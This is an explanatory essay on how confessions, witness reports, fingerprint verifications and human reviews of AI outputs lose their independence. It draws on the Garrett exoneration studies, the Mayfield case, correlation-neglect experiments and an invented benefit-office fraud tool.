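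In *Contaminated Confessions Revisited*, Garrett (2015) added 26 false confessions from exonerations over the next five years, all but two of which contained inside details. His updated count for the first set was 38 of 40, so the combined total was 62 of 66, or 94 percent.

Some of these people went to prison although DNA evidence had already excluded them. The abstract of Garrett's *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* puts the number in the second set at nine, but the article names eleven. In one Illinois case, three teenagers confessed to taking part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl. A state analyst testified that the samples came from one unknown male and matched none of the five boys accused of the crime. The prosecutor suggested that the girl might have had consensual sex with someone else in the three days before she died. The boys were convicted, and in 2011 new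 tests pointed to a convicted rapist twenty years older than them. The confessions should have looked doubtful once the DNA did not match, but prosecutors explained away the DNA instead. (Confessions can also change how examiners and other witnesses see their own evidence.)

These figures do not show how often people confess falsely, or how often police contaminate confessions in general. Garrett's sample contains only people whom DNA cleared, mostly after convictions for rape or murder. A false confession with no details might not persuade prosecutors or a jury, which would keep it out of the sample, so 94 percent may well be too high for false confessions as a whole. Garrett also could not compare his cases with ordinary confessions, because guilty people already know the details.

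He also had to infer contamination in most cases. An innocent person who was never at the scene might still have guessed a detail or heard it from someone else. Eddie Joe Lloyd said he learned about a green bottle at the scene by overhearing a conversation in a shop. Rumour is a much less likely explanation when a confession contains many correct details, and in a few cases the surviving recordings show officers supplying the answers.

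### Recording the whole interrogation

Garrett's main remedy is to record every interrogation in full. A court can then trace each detail to the person who mentioned it first. It can also see whether the suspect, like Washington, answered correctly only after a prompt and was wrong whenever he answered without one.

A partial recording can be worse than none. Twenty-two of the 38 interrogations in the first study were partially recorded. On tape, Bruce Godschalk seemed to volunteer that he had climbed through a window with a screen, but the detective said he had asked Godschalk about a screen before turning the recorder on. Chris Ochoa, a suspect in Texas, said that a detective stopped the tape whenever Ochoa got a detail wrong, told him the answer or showed him photographs, and then started it again. Of the 66 people in the two studies, apparently only Johnny Williams had his entire interrogation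 recorded, and he could not describe the crime at all.

Police training manuals also tell officers to keep certain facts secret and to avoid leading questions. Secrecy is sensible because it prevents suspects from learning those facts from the newspapers. But it makes contamination more damaging if the interrogators know the facts and nobody records what they say. In the New York trial of Jeffrey Deskovic, the prosecutor told the jury that police had kept their findings secret so that a suspect could not later claim to have heard them elsewhere. Deskovic was innocent, and Garrett thinks the police most likely told him the facts.

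A better precaution is to use an interrogator who does not know the secret facts, provided that nobody else in the room knows them. In the North Carolina case of Henry McCollum and Leon Brown, an officer testified that he had never visited the crime scene and so could not have suggested details such as the brand of beer found there. But another interrogator was the state laboratory's crime-scene expert. Both defendants were sentenced to death, and DNA evidence cleared them thirty years later.

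The strongest support for a confession is a fact that no police officer knows until the suspect reveals it, like the place where Manuel buried Isabelle Cooke. Even then, a court needs a good record of who knew what. Deskovic reportedly said he hit the victim with a Gatorade bottle, and police testified they searched the next day and found a Gatorade cap.

Garrett adds that recording helps little if courts ignore what the recordings show. He wants judges to examine a confession's reliability before trial and to let experts explain the research to juries. His cases cannot show whether the false convictions these reforms prevented would outnumber the true confessions they discouraged.

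### Tracing the facts in an AI-written summary

The same method works in the invented benefit office. Suppose the caseworker first reads the tool's summary of Ms Doyle's file. According to the summary, Ms Doyle receives regular undeclared wages of £200 a month, and the file contains no other explanation for the money. The caseworker then opens the bank statement and the claim form, looks up Ms Doyle's tax records, and writes that the evidence strongly supports the tool's finding of fraud. The caseworker can list the facts in her reasons and note how she learned each one, to see how much of that support she found herself.

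| Fact in her reasons | How it reached her | What it adds to the tool's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A man pays Ms Doyle £200 a month | Summary, then bank statement | A check that the tool read the statement correctly |
| Ms Doyle did not declare the money | Summary, then claim form | A check that the tool read the form correctly |
| The payments are wages | Summary only | Nothing |
| The file contains no other explanation | Summary only | Nothing |
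| No employer has reported paying her | Tax records the tool had not read | New evidence, slightly in Ms Doyle's favour |

The caseworker got two facts only from the AI, and the accusation depends on both. Without them, she knows only that a man sends Ms Doyle money and that Ms Doyle did not mention it, which is what one would expect if her brother were repaying a loan.

She should make this list while she works, or the software should log which pages she opens and when, because a day later she may believe that she noticed the wages herself, much as an officer may forget that he was the first to mention a shirt. An auditor can also look for copied mistakes. If the summary wrongly gives the payment as £220 and the caseworker's reasons repeat that figure, she probably did not take it from the bank statement.

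The list covers only the facts she used, which is its one serious gap. If the file held a scanned letter about the loan and the summary left it out, every entry in her list could be accurate and she would still not know about the letter. To find it, she would have to search the file herself, which she can do, and she can also phone the brother. Washington had no such way to find out what had happened in Culpeper, so everything he got right had to come from someone else.

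## How much a second agreement is worth

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a caseworker's confirmation should raise confidence in an allegation. Her list of where her facts came from does not show this. The ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the allegation is true than if it is false. If she confirms the allegation for 85 percent of fraudulent claims and 15 percent of honest ones, her confirmation has a ratio of 85 to 15, or about 5.7.

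Neither percentage is useful without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a prosecutor who shows that a couple's child rocks back and forth, and that only 3 percent of children who have not been abused do this. If only 3 percent of abused children rock too, the ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse. A caseworker who rubber-stamps every fraud flag also has a ratio of 1. She confirms the flags on honest claims as often as those on fraudulent ones, so her agreement is no evidence of fraud.

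Evidence changes the odds by multiplication. With two judgments, the rule is:

odds after both = starting odds × AI's ratio × human's ratio given what the AI said

The human's ratio must be the one for cases where the AI has already given its answer. It equals her ratio when she works alone only if the two judgments are *conditionally independent*, meaning that someone who knows whether a claim is fraudulent learns nothing more about the human's answer by hearing the AI's. Conditionally independent judges can still agree most of the time, because both are usually right, but they make the same mistake only as often as expected by chance.

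People often assume this kind of independence without checking it. At the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, a paediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. He squared that figure and told the court the chance of two was 1 in 73 million. Clark was convicted of murder and later cleared on appeal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, genes or surroundings may make some families prone to such deaths, so a second death is more likely where there has been a first. An office that multiplies its tool's ratio by its caseworker's makes the same mistake if something causes both to go wrong on the same claims.

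### A thousand claims

Suppose the invented benefit office receives 1,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, so the starting odds of fraud are 1 to 4. The tool correctly classifies 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 90 percent of the honest ones, so it flags 180 fraudulent claims and 80 honest ones. A fraudulent claim is 9 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one (90 percent against 10 percent), and this ratio of 9 raises the odds of fraud for a flagged claim to 9 to 4. Of the 260 flagged claims, 69 percent are fraudulent.

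A caseworker who is right 85 percent of the time now reviews the 260 claims independently. She confirms 153 of the 180 fraudulent claims and 12 of the 80 honest ones. Of the 165 claims she confirms, 93 percent are fraudulent. She wrongly clears 27 fraudulent claims, but she saves 68 honest people from losing their benefits.

Now suppose she has a *copying rate* of 80 percent, meaning that she adopts the tool's answer on 80 percent of the flagged claims and judges the rest herself, as accurately as before. She confirms 208 claims by copying, 64 of them honest, and about 33 more on her own judgment. Of the 241 claims she confirms, 72 percent are fraudulent and about 66 are honest.

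| Copying rate | Claims confirmed | Honest claims among them | Share fraudulent | Ratio of a confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 165 | 12 | 93% | 5.7 |
| 20% | 184 | 26 | 86% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 213 | 46 | 78% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 241 | 66 | 72% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 260 | 80 | 69% | 1.0 |

Even a little copying makes a second agreement worth much less. If the caseworker copies the AI on 20 percent of claims and judges the rest herself, her ratio halves and she confirms more than twice as many honest claims. She rarely makes mistakes of her own on honest claims, so the copied mistakes soon outnumber them.

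Copying does not weaken her rejections in the same way, because she rejects a flag only when she has judged the claim herself. About 28 percent of the claims she rejects are fraudulent, whether she copies 80 percent of the time or never. Copying 80 percent of the time does reduce the number of claims she rejects, from 95 to 19.

The value of an agreement also depends on how sure the office needs to be. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare disease that a doctor should treat only if the diagnosis is probable enough. Neither the doctor nor the AI can reach that level alone, but they can together if they draw on different evidence. The same can happen at the benefit office if it stops payments only when fraud is at least 90 percent probable. A flag alone gives 69 percent, and the caseworker's judgment alone would give 59 percent.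 If the two judgments are independent, together they give 93 percent, which is enough to stop the payment. With a copying rate of 80 percent, the same two judgments in the log give less than 90 percent, which is not enough.

The copying model is crude because it assumes the caseworker copies at random. A tired caseworker may copy mainly on confusing claims, where the tool is also most likely to be wrong, and then the figures would be worse. The office can't infer the copying rate from how often she agrees with the tool, because she would also agree often with a very accurate one. It has to run a deliberate test for copying.

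### Evidence that both judges hold

A caseworker who never copies the tool's answer may still rely on the same evidence as the tool. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this case in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They treat evidence as a collection of *cues*, small pieces of information that tend to point towards the truth, though any one of them can mislead. In the benefit office, a cue might be a regular deposit or a missing payslip. The person and the AI each hold some cues, and they may share a few.

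A judge's *capability*, written τ, is the number of cues the judge has multiplied by how informative each one is. When the two possible answers start out equally likely, a judge working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. A judge who is right 80 percent of the time has a τ of about 1.42.

The *overlap coefficient*, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already holds. It is 0 if they have no cues in common and 1 if the human holds everything the AI does. Each judge adds up the cues into a single score, the logarithm of the odds. The person then multiplies her own score by a weight w_H and the AI's by a weight w_A, adds the results, and decides by whether the total is positive or negative. If she allows correctly for the overlap, the best weights are:

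w_H = (τ_H − λτ_A) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

w_A = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

The probability that the combined decision is right is:

Φ[ (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A λ τ_A)) ]

The last term under the square root is the penalty for shared cues. A misleading shared cue shifts both scores in the same wrong direction.

If the two judges are equally capable, both weights become 1/(1 + λ) and the probability simplifies to Φ(√(τ/(1 + λ))). For two judges who are each right 80 percent of the time, the probability is 88 percent with no overlap, 83 percent with half overlap and 80 percent with full overlap. At full overlap the second judge adds nothing, because each score gets a weight of one half and the same evidence counts only once.

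When two judges share half their cues, the second judgment loses more than half of its benefit. If each judge has ten cues and they share five, someone who saw all fifteen distinct cues would be right 85 percent of the time. Someone who combines only the two scores would be right 83 percent of the time, because both scores include the five shared cues and she can't correct for the double counting. This favors showing reviewers the tool's reasons as well as its score, although doing so also exposes them to its answer.

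The overlap coefficient, λ, can mislead when it is used to assess a second check. Suppose the tool uses 100 cues and the caseworker uses ten, all of which are among the tool's 100. She has only a tenth of the tool's evidence, so λ is 10 percent, which makes her check look largely independent. But the formula gives her score a weight of zero, because the tool has already used all her evidence. To judge how much her agreement is worth, the office should ask what share of her evidence the tool already had.

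### Counting the same evidence twice

People who combine two opinions may treat evidence the opinions share as if it were separate, an error called *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues give the example of a physician who adds her reading of a test result to an AI recommendation that already takes that result into account. If the physician and the AI each put the odds of disease at 4 to 1 on identical evidence, multiplying their odds gives 16 to 1, or 94 percent, but the correct probability is still 80 percent.

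Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for this bias by paying people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. In one round, four equally reliable computers produced estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw those four numbers. The other saw the 12, followed by the average of 12 with each of the others (10.5, 11 and 6). Both groups had the same information, and the best estimate was 7.75, the average of the four original numbers. Anyone in the second group who averaged the four numbers they saw would get 9.88, because the 12 was included in all of them.

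Enke and Zimmermann report neglect on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the overlapping numbers and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the separate ones. Most people either corrected for the overlap almost fully or hardly at all. The bias nearly vanished when there were only two numbers to combine. Most people also answered correctly after working with both the overlapping and the separate versions, so they could do the arithmetic once they noticed the problem. These results are encouraging for an office with one tool and one caseworker, though real files don't show who got their information from whom.

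People can give overlapping evidence too much weight or too little. In *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, Hossain and Okui (2019) found that participants overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalued weakly correlated ones.

When two judges are equally capable, a person who ignores the correlation between their scores becomes too confident but still makes the same decisions. She should weight the two scores equally anyway, and doubling both weights doesn't change whether the total is positive or negative. Her overconfidence is still harmful if the office acts only when confidence is above a threshold such as 90 percent.

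If the AI is weaker than the person, neglecting the overlap between them can make her decisions worse. Suppose a caseworker uses twelve cues and is right 80 percent of the time. A tool that uses one of those twelve gives her no new information, but she counts that cue twice, and her accuracy falls to 79.3 percent. A more capable tool that uses four of the twelve lowers it to 78.6 percent, because those four cues get twice the weight of the others. With a tool that uses all twelve, her accuracy is back to 80 percent, because she counts every cue twice and their relative weights don't change.

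Kong and colleagues call the range in which a person does better without the AI the *impairment* region. Someone who ignores the overlap and otherwise trusts the AI fully is in this region when the overlap λ is above one half and the AI's capability is less than 2λ − 1 times her own. Trusting the AI less gives her some protection. If she gives its score half weight, a weak AI can hurt her only when the overlap exceeds three quarters. The losses in this example are small, never more than about one and a half percentage points at full trust, so copying is probably the greater risk for an office.

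A sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with a person who ignores the overlap between its score and hers. This would not happen if she weighted both scores correctly, because she could give her own a weight of zero.

### How much weight workers gave a chatbot

Kong and colleagues applied their model to data from the *ChatBench* experiment (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), in which paid online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the part that Kong and colleagues used, workers answered each question alone and said how confident they were. They then discussed it with a chatbot and answered again, earning ten cents for each correct answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

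Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, keeping only conversations in which the chatbot recommended a definite option. Workers' accuracy rose from 61 percent alone to 82 percent with the chatbot. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85 percent, but GPT-4o alone reached 88 percent. Workers with Llama reached 79.5 percent, against 78.7 percent for Llama alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

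Workers gave GPT-4o only about a quarter of the rational weight (0.285, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.246 to 0.322), yet they followed it in 70 percent of the cases where they disagreed with it. The weight applies to the logarithm of the odds, so a chatbot with odds of 199 to 1 of being right influenced them roughly as if its odds were 4.5 to 1, which is still enough to change a hesitant person's mind.

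This evidence doesn't show that the workers were irrational. Kong and colleagues estimated the AI's reliability on each question from up to fifty attempts, while each worker saw a single conversation and could not know that the chatbot got that question right every time. The workers could also read the chatbot's reasoning, which the researchers' model lacked. The researchers simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using only the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama, apparently because workers had been catching some of Llama's bad arguments.

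The estimated overlap was about 20 percent in mathematics, 4 percent in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. By model, it was 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama. These estimates are uncertain, as a second method put the overlap at 48 percent for GPT-4o and 37 percent for Llama, reversing their order. The two methods also give different results on correlation neglect. One implies that workers allowed for about a third of the overlap, and the other implies that they allowed for all of it.

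ChatBench therefore gives much stronger support to the finding that workers underused a strong AI than to the warning about weak AIs. At the workers' low level of trust, the model predicts harm only if the overlap exceeds about 86 percent, and the overlap was well below that for both chatbots. Quiz questions are also a poor guide to a benefit office, where the tool and the caseworker may be working from the same file.

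### Two blind readers of one file

Hiding the tool's answer prevents the caseworker from copying it, but she and the tool still rely on some of the same information. Suppose the office hides every flag, and she still judges 85 percent of the 800 honest claims correctly and misjudges the other 120. If her mistakes had nothing to do with the tool's, 12 of the 120 would be among the 80 honest claims that the tool flagged.

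But suppose the tool flagged those 80 honest claims because their bank statements look like records of wages, as Ms Doyle's does, and the caseworker misreads 48 of them for the same reason. Her other 72 mistakes are spread over the remaining 720 honest claims. Her overall accuracy hasn't changed, and she hasn't copied anything. But she now confirms 153 fraudulent claims and 48 honest ones, so only 76 percent of the claims she confirms are fraudulent. Her ratio has fallen from 5.7 to 1.4, about the same as that of a caseworker who sees the flags and copies three in five.

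Adding more blind readers would not solve this. Under Condorcet's classical theorem, a large enough jury will almost certainly reach the right verdict by majority if each juror is right more often than not and the jurors are independent of one another given the truth. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors all see the same evidence. If we know that a defendant is guilty and hear that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, we can infer that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit too, even if none of them has spoken to another.

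In this model, the jurors' votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. As the jury grows, it corrects individual misreadings of the evidence, and its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If one file in ten would mislead even an ideal reader, a thousand careful readers who never confer will still misjudge about one file in ten.

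## What happens when examiners and witnesses know the first result

A juror who hears about a confession, an eyewitness and a fingerprint will usually count three pieces of evidence against the accused. That count is right only if the witness and the fingerprint examiner would have given the same answers if nobody had confessed. Witnesses and examiners often begin with their own evidence, unlike the jurors in Dietrich and List's model, but they lose that advantage when they learn what another source found.

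### Witnesses who hear about a confession

Hasel and Kassin (2009), in *On the Presumption of Evidentiary Independence*, staged a theft in front of people who believed it was real. The witnesses then either picked someone from a lineup that did not include the thief or picked nobody. Two days later, the researchers told them that certain people in the lineup had confessed or denied guilt under interrogation. Among witnesses who had picked one person and were told that another had confessed, 61 percent changed their identification. Half of those who had picked nobody then chose the person who had reportedly confessed.

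Half of the witnesses who had correctly picked nobody changed their answer and accused an innocent person. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research on false confessions, reports that witnesses were often confident when they chose the confessor, so a court could not have spotted the mistaken identifications by asking how certain the witnesses felt.

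The experiment limits how strong such an identification can be as evidence. If half of these witnesses would pick an innocent suspect who has confessed, the likelihood ratio is at most 2, even if all of them would pick a guilty one. Witnesses to a real crime may have seen the culprit for longer and may be harder to sway, so the limit could be higher outside the laboratory.

A witness who changes her mind after learning of a confession may be reasoning sensibly, since people who confess are usually thought to be guilty. But the court already has the confession, and it called the witness to find out what she saw. If her identification now rests partly on the confession, the court counts the confession twice, much as Enke and Zimmermann's participants counted the same estimate several times. Telling witnesses to be careful does not solve this, because even if a witness gave the confession the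 right weight, her identification would partly repeat evidence the court already has.

News of a confession can also lead alibi witnesses to stop supporting a suspect. In an experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, researchers accused a woman of stealing money from an office, although the participants had been with her next door at the time. Of the participants who heard that she denied the theft, 95 percent continued to vouch for her, compared with 45 percent of those who heard that she had admitted it aloud but refused to sign a confession. Alibi witnesses for John Kogut, an innocent man who confessed to a murder in New York, confirmed where he had been that night but withdrew their support after learning that he had confessed.

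### Confessions in the exoneration files

Kassin, Bogart and Kerner (2012), in *Confessions That Corrupt*, looked for this effect in the files of the Innocence Project, an American organization that uses DNA tests to clear people of crimes they did not commit. Multiple evidence errors were present in 78 percent of the false-confession cases, significantly more often than in cases of mistaken eyewitnesses. Bad forensic science accompanied false confessions most often, followed by mistaken identifications and then lying informants. In cases with several errors, the confession had most often come first.

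The order matters because a confession cannot influence a witness who has already spoken. But the order doesn't prove that the confession caused the later errors, because two other habits would leave the same pattern in the files. Detectives who press an innocent suspect until he confesses may press witnesses just as hard. Prosecutors with a doubtful confession may also look for more evidence and accept whatever they find.

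As with Garrett's sample, these files leave out cases that prosecutors dropped early. If prosecutors tend to drop a case when the laboratory contradicts a confession, the 78 percent figure is too high for false confessions in general. Kassin, Bogart and Kerner, however, believe their findings understate the problem. The staged theft is much better evidence than these files that a confession can change what a witness reports, but the files do show that confessions and other faulty evidence occur together in real convictions.

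### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations and sent images of the fingerprints on the bag to other countries. According to the US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Terry Green, a supervisor at the FBI Laboratory, marked seven features on one of the prints and searched databases covering more than 47 million people. The computer returned lists of up to 20 candidates, ranked by similarity. Green decided that the fourth candidate on one list was a match and stopped comparing the others. That candidate was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whom police had arrested as a teenager.

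The laboratory required a second examiner to verify every identification. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, assigned this to John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience. Massey knew that a colleague had already declared a match, and he agreed with it. Wieners then reviewed the result with Massey and the first examiner and concurred. Another unit chief carried out a "peer review", which checked the format of the report but did not examine the fingerprint.

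The upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's finger. Wieners said it gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that it came from a separate touch. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally, and both noticed differences. One of them did not believe the separate-touch explanation but did not have time to study the prints. He thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

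On 13 April the Spanish police laboratory reported a negative result. The FBI Laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, and agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. The judge ordered an outside examination, and Mayfield's lawyers chose Kenneth Moses from three names that the FBI Laboratory had recommended. On 19 May, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. That same day the FBI learned that the Spanish had matched it to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. After Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, the FBI withdrew its identification and apologized.

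### Where the checks stopped being separate

The computer search had already made the check less independent before any examiner looked at Mayfield's print. In an ordinary investigation, detectives suspect someone for other reasons and then compare his fingerprints, so a close resemblance would be a surprising coincidence if he were innocent. Here the computer selected Mayfield because of the resemblance. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* says that a search of a huge database finds the prints "most likely to confuse an examiner". Mayfield's and Daoud's prints had as many as ten features in a similar arrangement, which the OIG considered extremely unusual. One fingerprint examiner told the OIG that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one had started with a computer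 search. He did not say what share of correct identifications start that way, so his figures can't be used to calculate an error rate.

This is selection dependence, and it affected everyone who later compared the two prints. Green made it worse after seeing Mayfield's print. He changed the type or position of five of the seven features he had marked for the search, each time to fit Mayfield's print better. Daoud's print later showed that Green had been right the first time about four of those five. Green eventually listed 15 points of similarity, but five of them did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurs that he had read as ridge details with Mayfield's print in front of him. The OIG calls this circular reasoning, because the Madrid print now seemed to contain details that had come from Mayfield's.

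Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased him. Massey's verification is harder to judge. A panel of fingerprint experts that reviewed the case for the FBI concluded that knowing Green's answer had "tainted" it too, but the OIG did not find enough evidence to support this. Massey did not depend on Green for work or promotion, and he had waited for the original inked prints before deciding. But he refused to be interviewed and left no notes, so nobody can say how he reached his conclusion.

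The OIG gave weight to the fact that Moses, an outsider with no colleagues to please, had made the same mistake. That is a good reason to doubt that office loyalty explains the error, but it is weak evidence that knowing the FBI's answer did no harm, because Moses also had that answer and the FBI's choice of suspect. He later described how eight matching features shifted his mind "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

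A blind verifier might have failed too, since the similar features were really there. Knowing the first result also does not make agreement inevitable. The Spanish examiners knew that the FBI had declared a match and still rejected it, though they had already reported a negative result and so had an earlier answer of their own to defend. A second candidate, whom police had found without help from the fingerprint search, finally settled the matter.

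The mistaken fingerprint match also led to information that made it seem more reliable. Agents investigated Mayfield only because of the match, and they learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The laboratory knew none of this when it identified him, but it did know by the time the Spanish objected. Wieners conceded that examiners might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a homely figure from American advertising. The OIG agreed that what agents had learned about Mayfield had probably discouraged examiners from reconsidering the match.

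### How much difference blindness makes

Wieners told the OIG that he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The OIG saw two possible explanations. Examiners who expect a check may declare only clear matches, or verifiers may be missing errors. A high rate of agreement is consistent with both, so to tell them apart a laboratory has to compare verifiers who know the first examiner's answer with verifiers who don't.

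Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, cite a comparison of blind and non-blind verification in firearms casework, where examiners decide whether a particular gun fired a bullet. The odds that the second examiner would disagree with the first were five times higher when the second was blind to the first result. This is strong evidence that knowing the result affects verifiers, but it does not show how many errors the blind examiners caught, because a blind examiner who disagrees may be the one who is wrong. Scurich and Albright want laboratories to abandon verification by people who know the first result, and they say research on how well blind verification works is urgently needed.

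*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that fingerprint examiners wrongly excluded the true source in 8.8 percent of comparisons where the prints matched. The researchers estimated that a second examiner working independently would have repeated 19 percent of these errors. If the two examiners' errors had been unrelated, the second would have repeated only about 9 percent. Two examiners who never communicate are therefore about twice as likely to share this mistake as chance would predict, presumably because some prints are hard for everyone. By the same estimate, blind verification would still catch the other 81 percent, partly because a few examiners make a disproportionate share of the errors, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to make fewer.

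These errors were missed matches, whereas Mayfield was the victim of a false match, which is much rarer. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* summarizes a study of palm prints in which 226 examiners made false identifications at a rate of 0.7 percent and false exclusions at 9.5 percent. Blind verification may not catch four fifths of false matches, as it did with missed ones, because when a database search has picked out the closest wrong person among millions, a second examiner is probably more likely than usual to be fooled by the same resemblance.

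Experiments that change only what examiners know about a case have mostly been small. Kassin and colleagues describe one from 2006, in which Dror and Charlton gave a handful of fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the experts had judged months or years earlier in real cases. Misleading information about the suspect, included with some pairs, led the experts to reverse 17 percent of judgments that had been correct. With so few experts, the true figure could be much lower or higher. Other studies have found that when people believed a suspect had confessed, polygraph examiners saw more deception in the suspect's chart and lay people were more likely to match the suspect's handwriting to a bank robber's note. Yet in a survey of hundreds of forensic examiners, respondents tended to deny that such information affected their own judgments.

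Bias is also only one source of error. In a 2023 proficiency test that Scurich and Albright analyse, examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun that had fired none of them. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun. On the other three, examiners declared a false match 19 percent of the time. A committee of their professional association asked some of them why. Some had let expectations or irrelevant information sway them. Others had treated a lack of differences as a match, or had misunderstood their laboratory's rules on inconclusive results and guessed, which blind review would not prevent.

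The OIG's *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification* reports that, after the Mayfield case, the laboratory had different examiners repeat 16 earlier identifications from computer searches without knowing the original conclusions, and they confirmed all 16. That is reassuring, but 16 cases are too few to show that errors were rare. If one identification in ten had been wrong, a recheck that caught every error would still have confirmed all 16 about 18 percent of the time. The laboratory had also chosen these cases because they relied on digital images, which turned out to have nothing to do with Mayfield's misidentification.

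### Recording the trace first

Forensic scientists have a remedy called *sequential unmasking*. The examiner first studies only the trace from the crime scene and records what it shows. She sees the suspect's print only after that, and learns other facts about the case later, if she needs them. She may change her mind at any stage, but the first record stays in the file, so anyone can see what she changed and what she had just learned when she changed it.

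Green left a record of this kind unintentionally, because he had to mark seven features to run the computer search. Without those marks, the OIG could not have shown that he reinterpreted five of the features. He routinely ignored the marks once he began comparing prints, and no rule prohibited this. The OIG recommended that examiners document the crime-scene print before the comparison and give less weight to any feature they notice only after seeing the suspect's print.

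Full documentation would be slow for computer searches, most of which find nobody. The OIG therefore suggested that examiners first glance through the candidates. If one looked promising, they would put that print aside, finish documenting the crime-scene print, and then compare the two. This saves a lot of work but gives up some protection, because an examiner who has just seen a promising candidate may already be looking for its features in the crime-scene print. The seven marks Green made before the search were less exposed to this risk.

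An FBI review team proposed mixing decoy prints into one blind verification per case. Up to 10 percent of these verifications would contain no match, so the verifier could not assume there was one to find. The OIG liked the decoys but noticed that verifiers would know which check was the blind one and could relax for the rest. It preferred to include false pairs in a small share of all verifications, and to stop the first examiner from choosing them. A decoy has to be a close non-match to test whether the verifier is looking carefully, and one of the OIG's consultants warned that these are rare and would be hard to find.

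The OIG also worried that the laboratory treated a verifier's refusal to agree as a conflict for a supervisor to resolve. This implied that one of the two examiners had made a mistake, and it gave the verifier a reason to agree. The OIG suggested giving the prints to new examiners who would start over. It accepted that its documentation reforms would require more staff or fewer cases.

These procedures keep the suspect's print and a colleague's answer from influencing an examiner, but a detective can still tell the examiner that the suspect has confessed. Kassin and colleagues recommend shielding both forensic examiners and lay witnesses from confessions to keep their judgments independent. A fingerprint examiner should lose almost no useful information this way, because a confession has no bearing on where a ridge ends. Shielding is harder for a pathologist deciding whether a death was a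 suicide or a murder, because she may need to know about a note or a locked door. She can examine the body and write down her findings before anyone tells her about either.

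## How seeing the AI's answer first changes a reviewer's judgment

Unlike that pathologist, most people who review AI judgments see the machine's answer before they form their own view. This makes the review less independent, but it can make the final decision more accurate.

### Anchoring and automation bias

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people's estimates shift towards a number they see first, even an irrelevant one. This effect, called *anchoring*, occurs whether or not the number comes from a machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to adopt a wrong answer or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

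Suppose one caseworker confirms Ms Doyle's fraud flag without opening the bank statement. This is automation bias, and more time or closer supervision might correct it. Another caseworker reads every page, but the banner at the top of her screen shows "91% likely". She puts the chance of fraud at 70 percent, when she would have put it at 30 without the banner. She has anchored on the tool's figure, and a supervisor watching her work would see nothing wrong.

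Anchoring and automation bias are hard to tell apart in practice, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) treats anchoring as a form of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, though the most experienced did better than the others.

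### How far a reviewer moves

Researchers often measure the pull of advice with the *weight of advice*, the distance a person moves from her first answer towards the advice, divided by the gap between the two:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20 percent of the cells in an image are tumour cells. An AI's estimate is 40 percent, and she revises hers to 30. She moved 10 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight she gave the AI's estimate is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the AI's estimate and 1 if she had adopted it. A negative weight would mean that she had moved away from it.

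A reviewer who moves halfway toward the AI's answer can turn a disagreement into an agreement. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells. The pathologist's first estimate was below that threshold, but her final estimate was above it, like the AI's. If the laboratory records only whether the sample qualifies, the record will show that she and the AI fully agreed.

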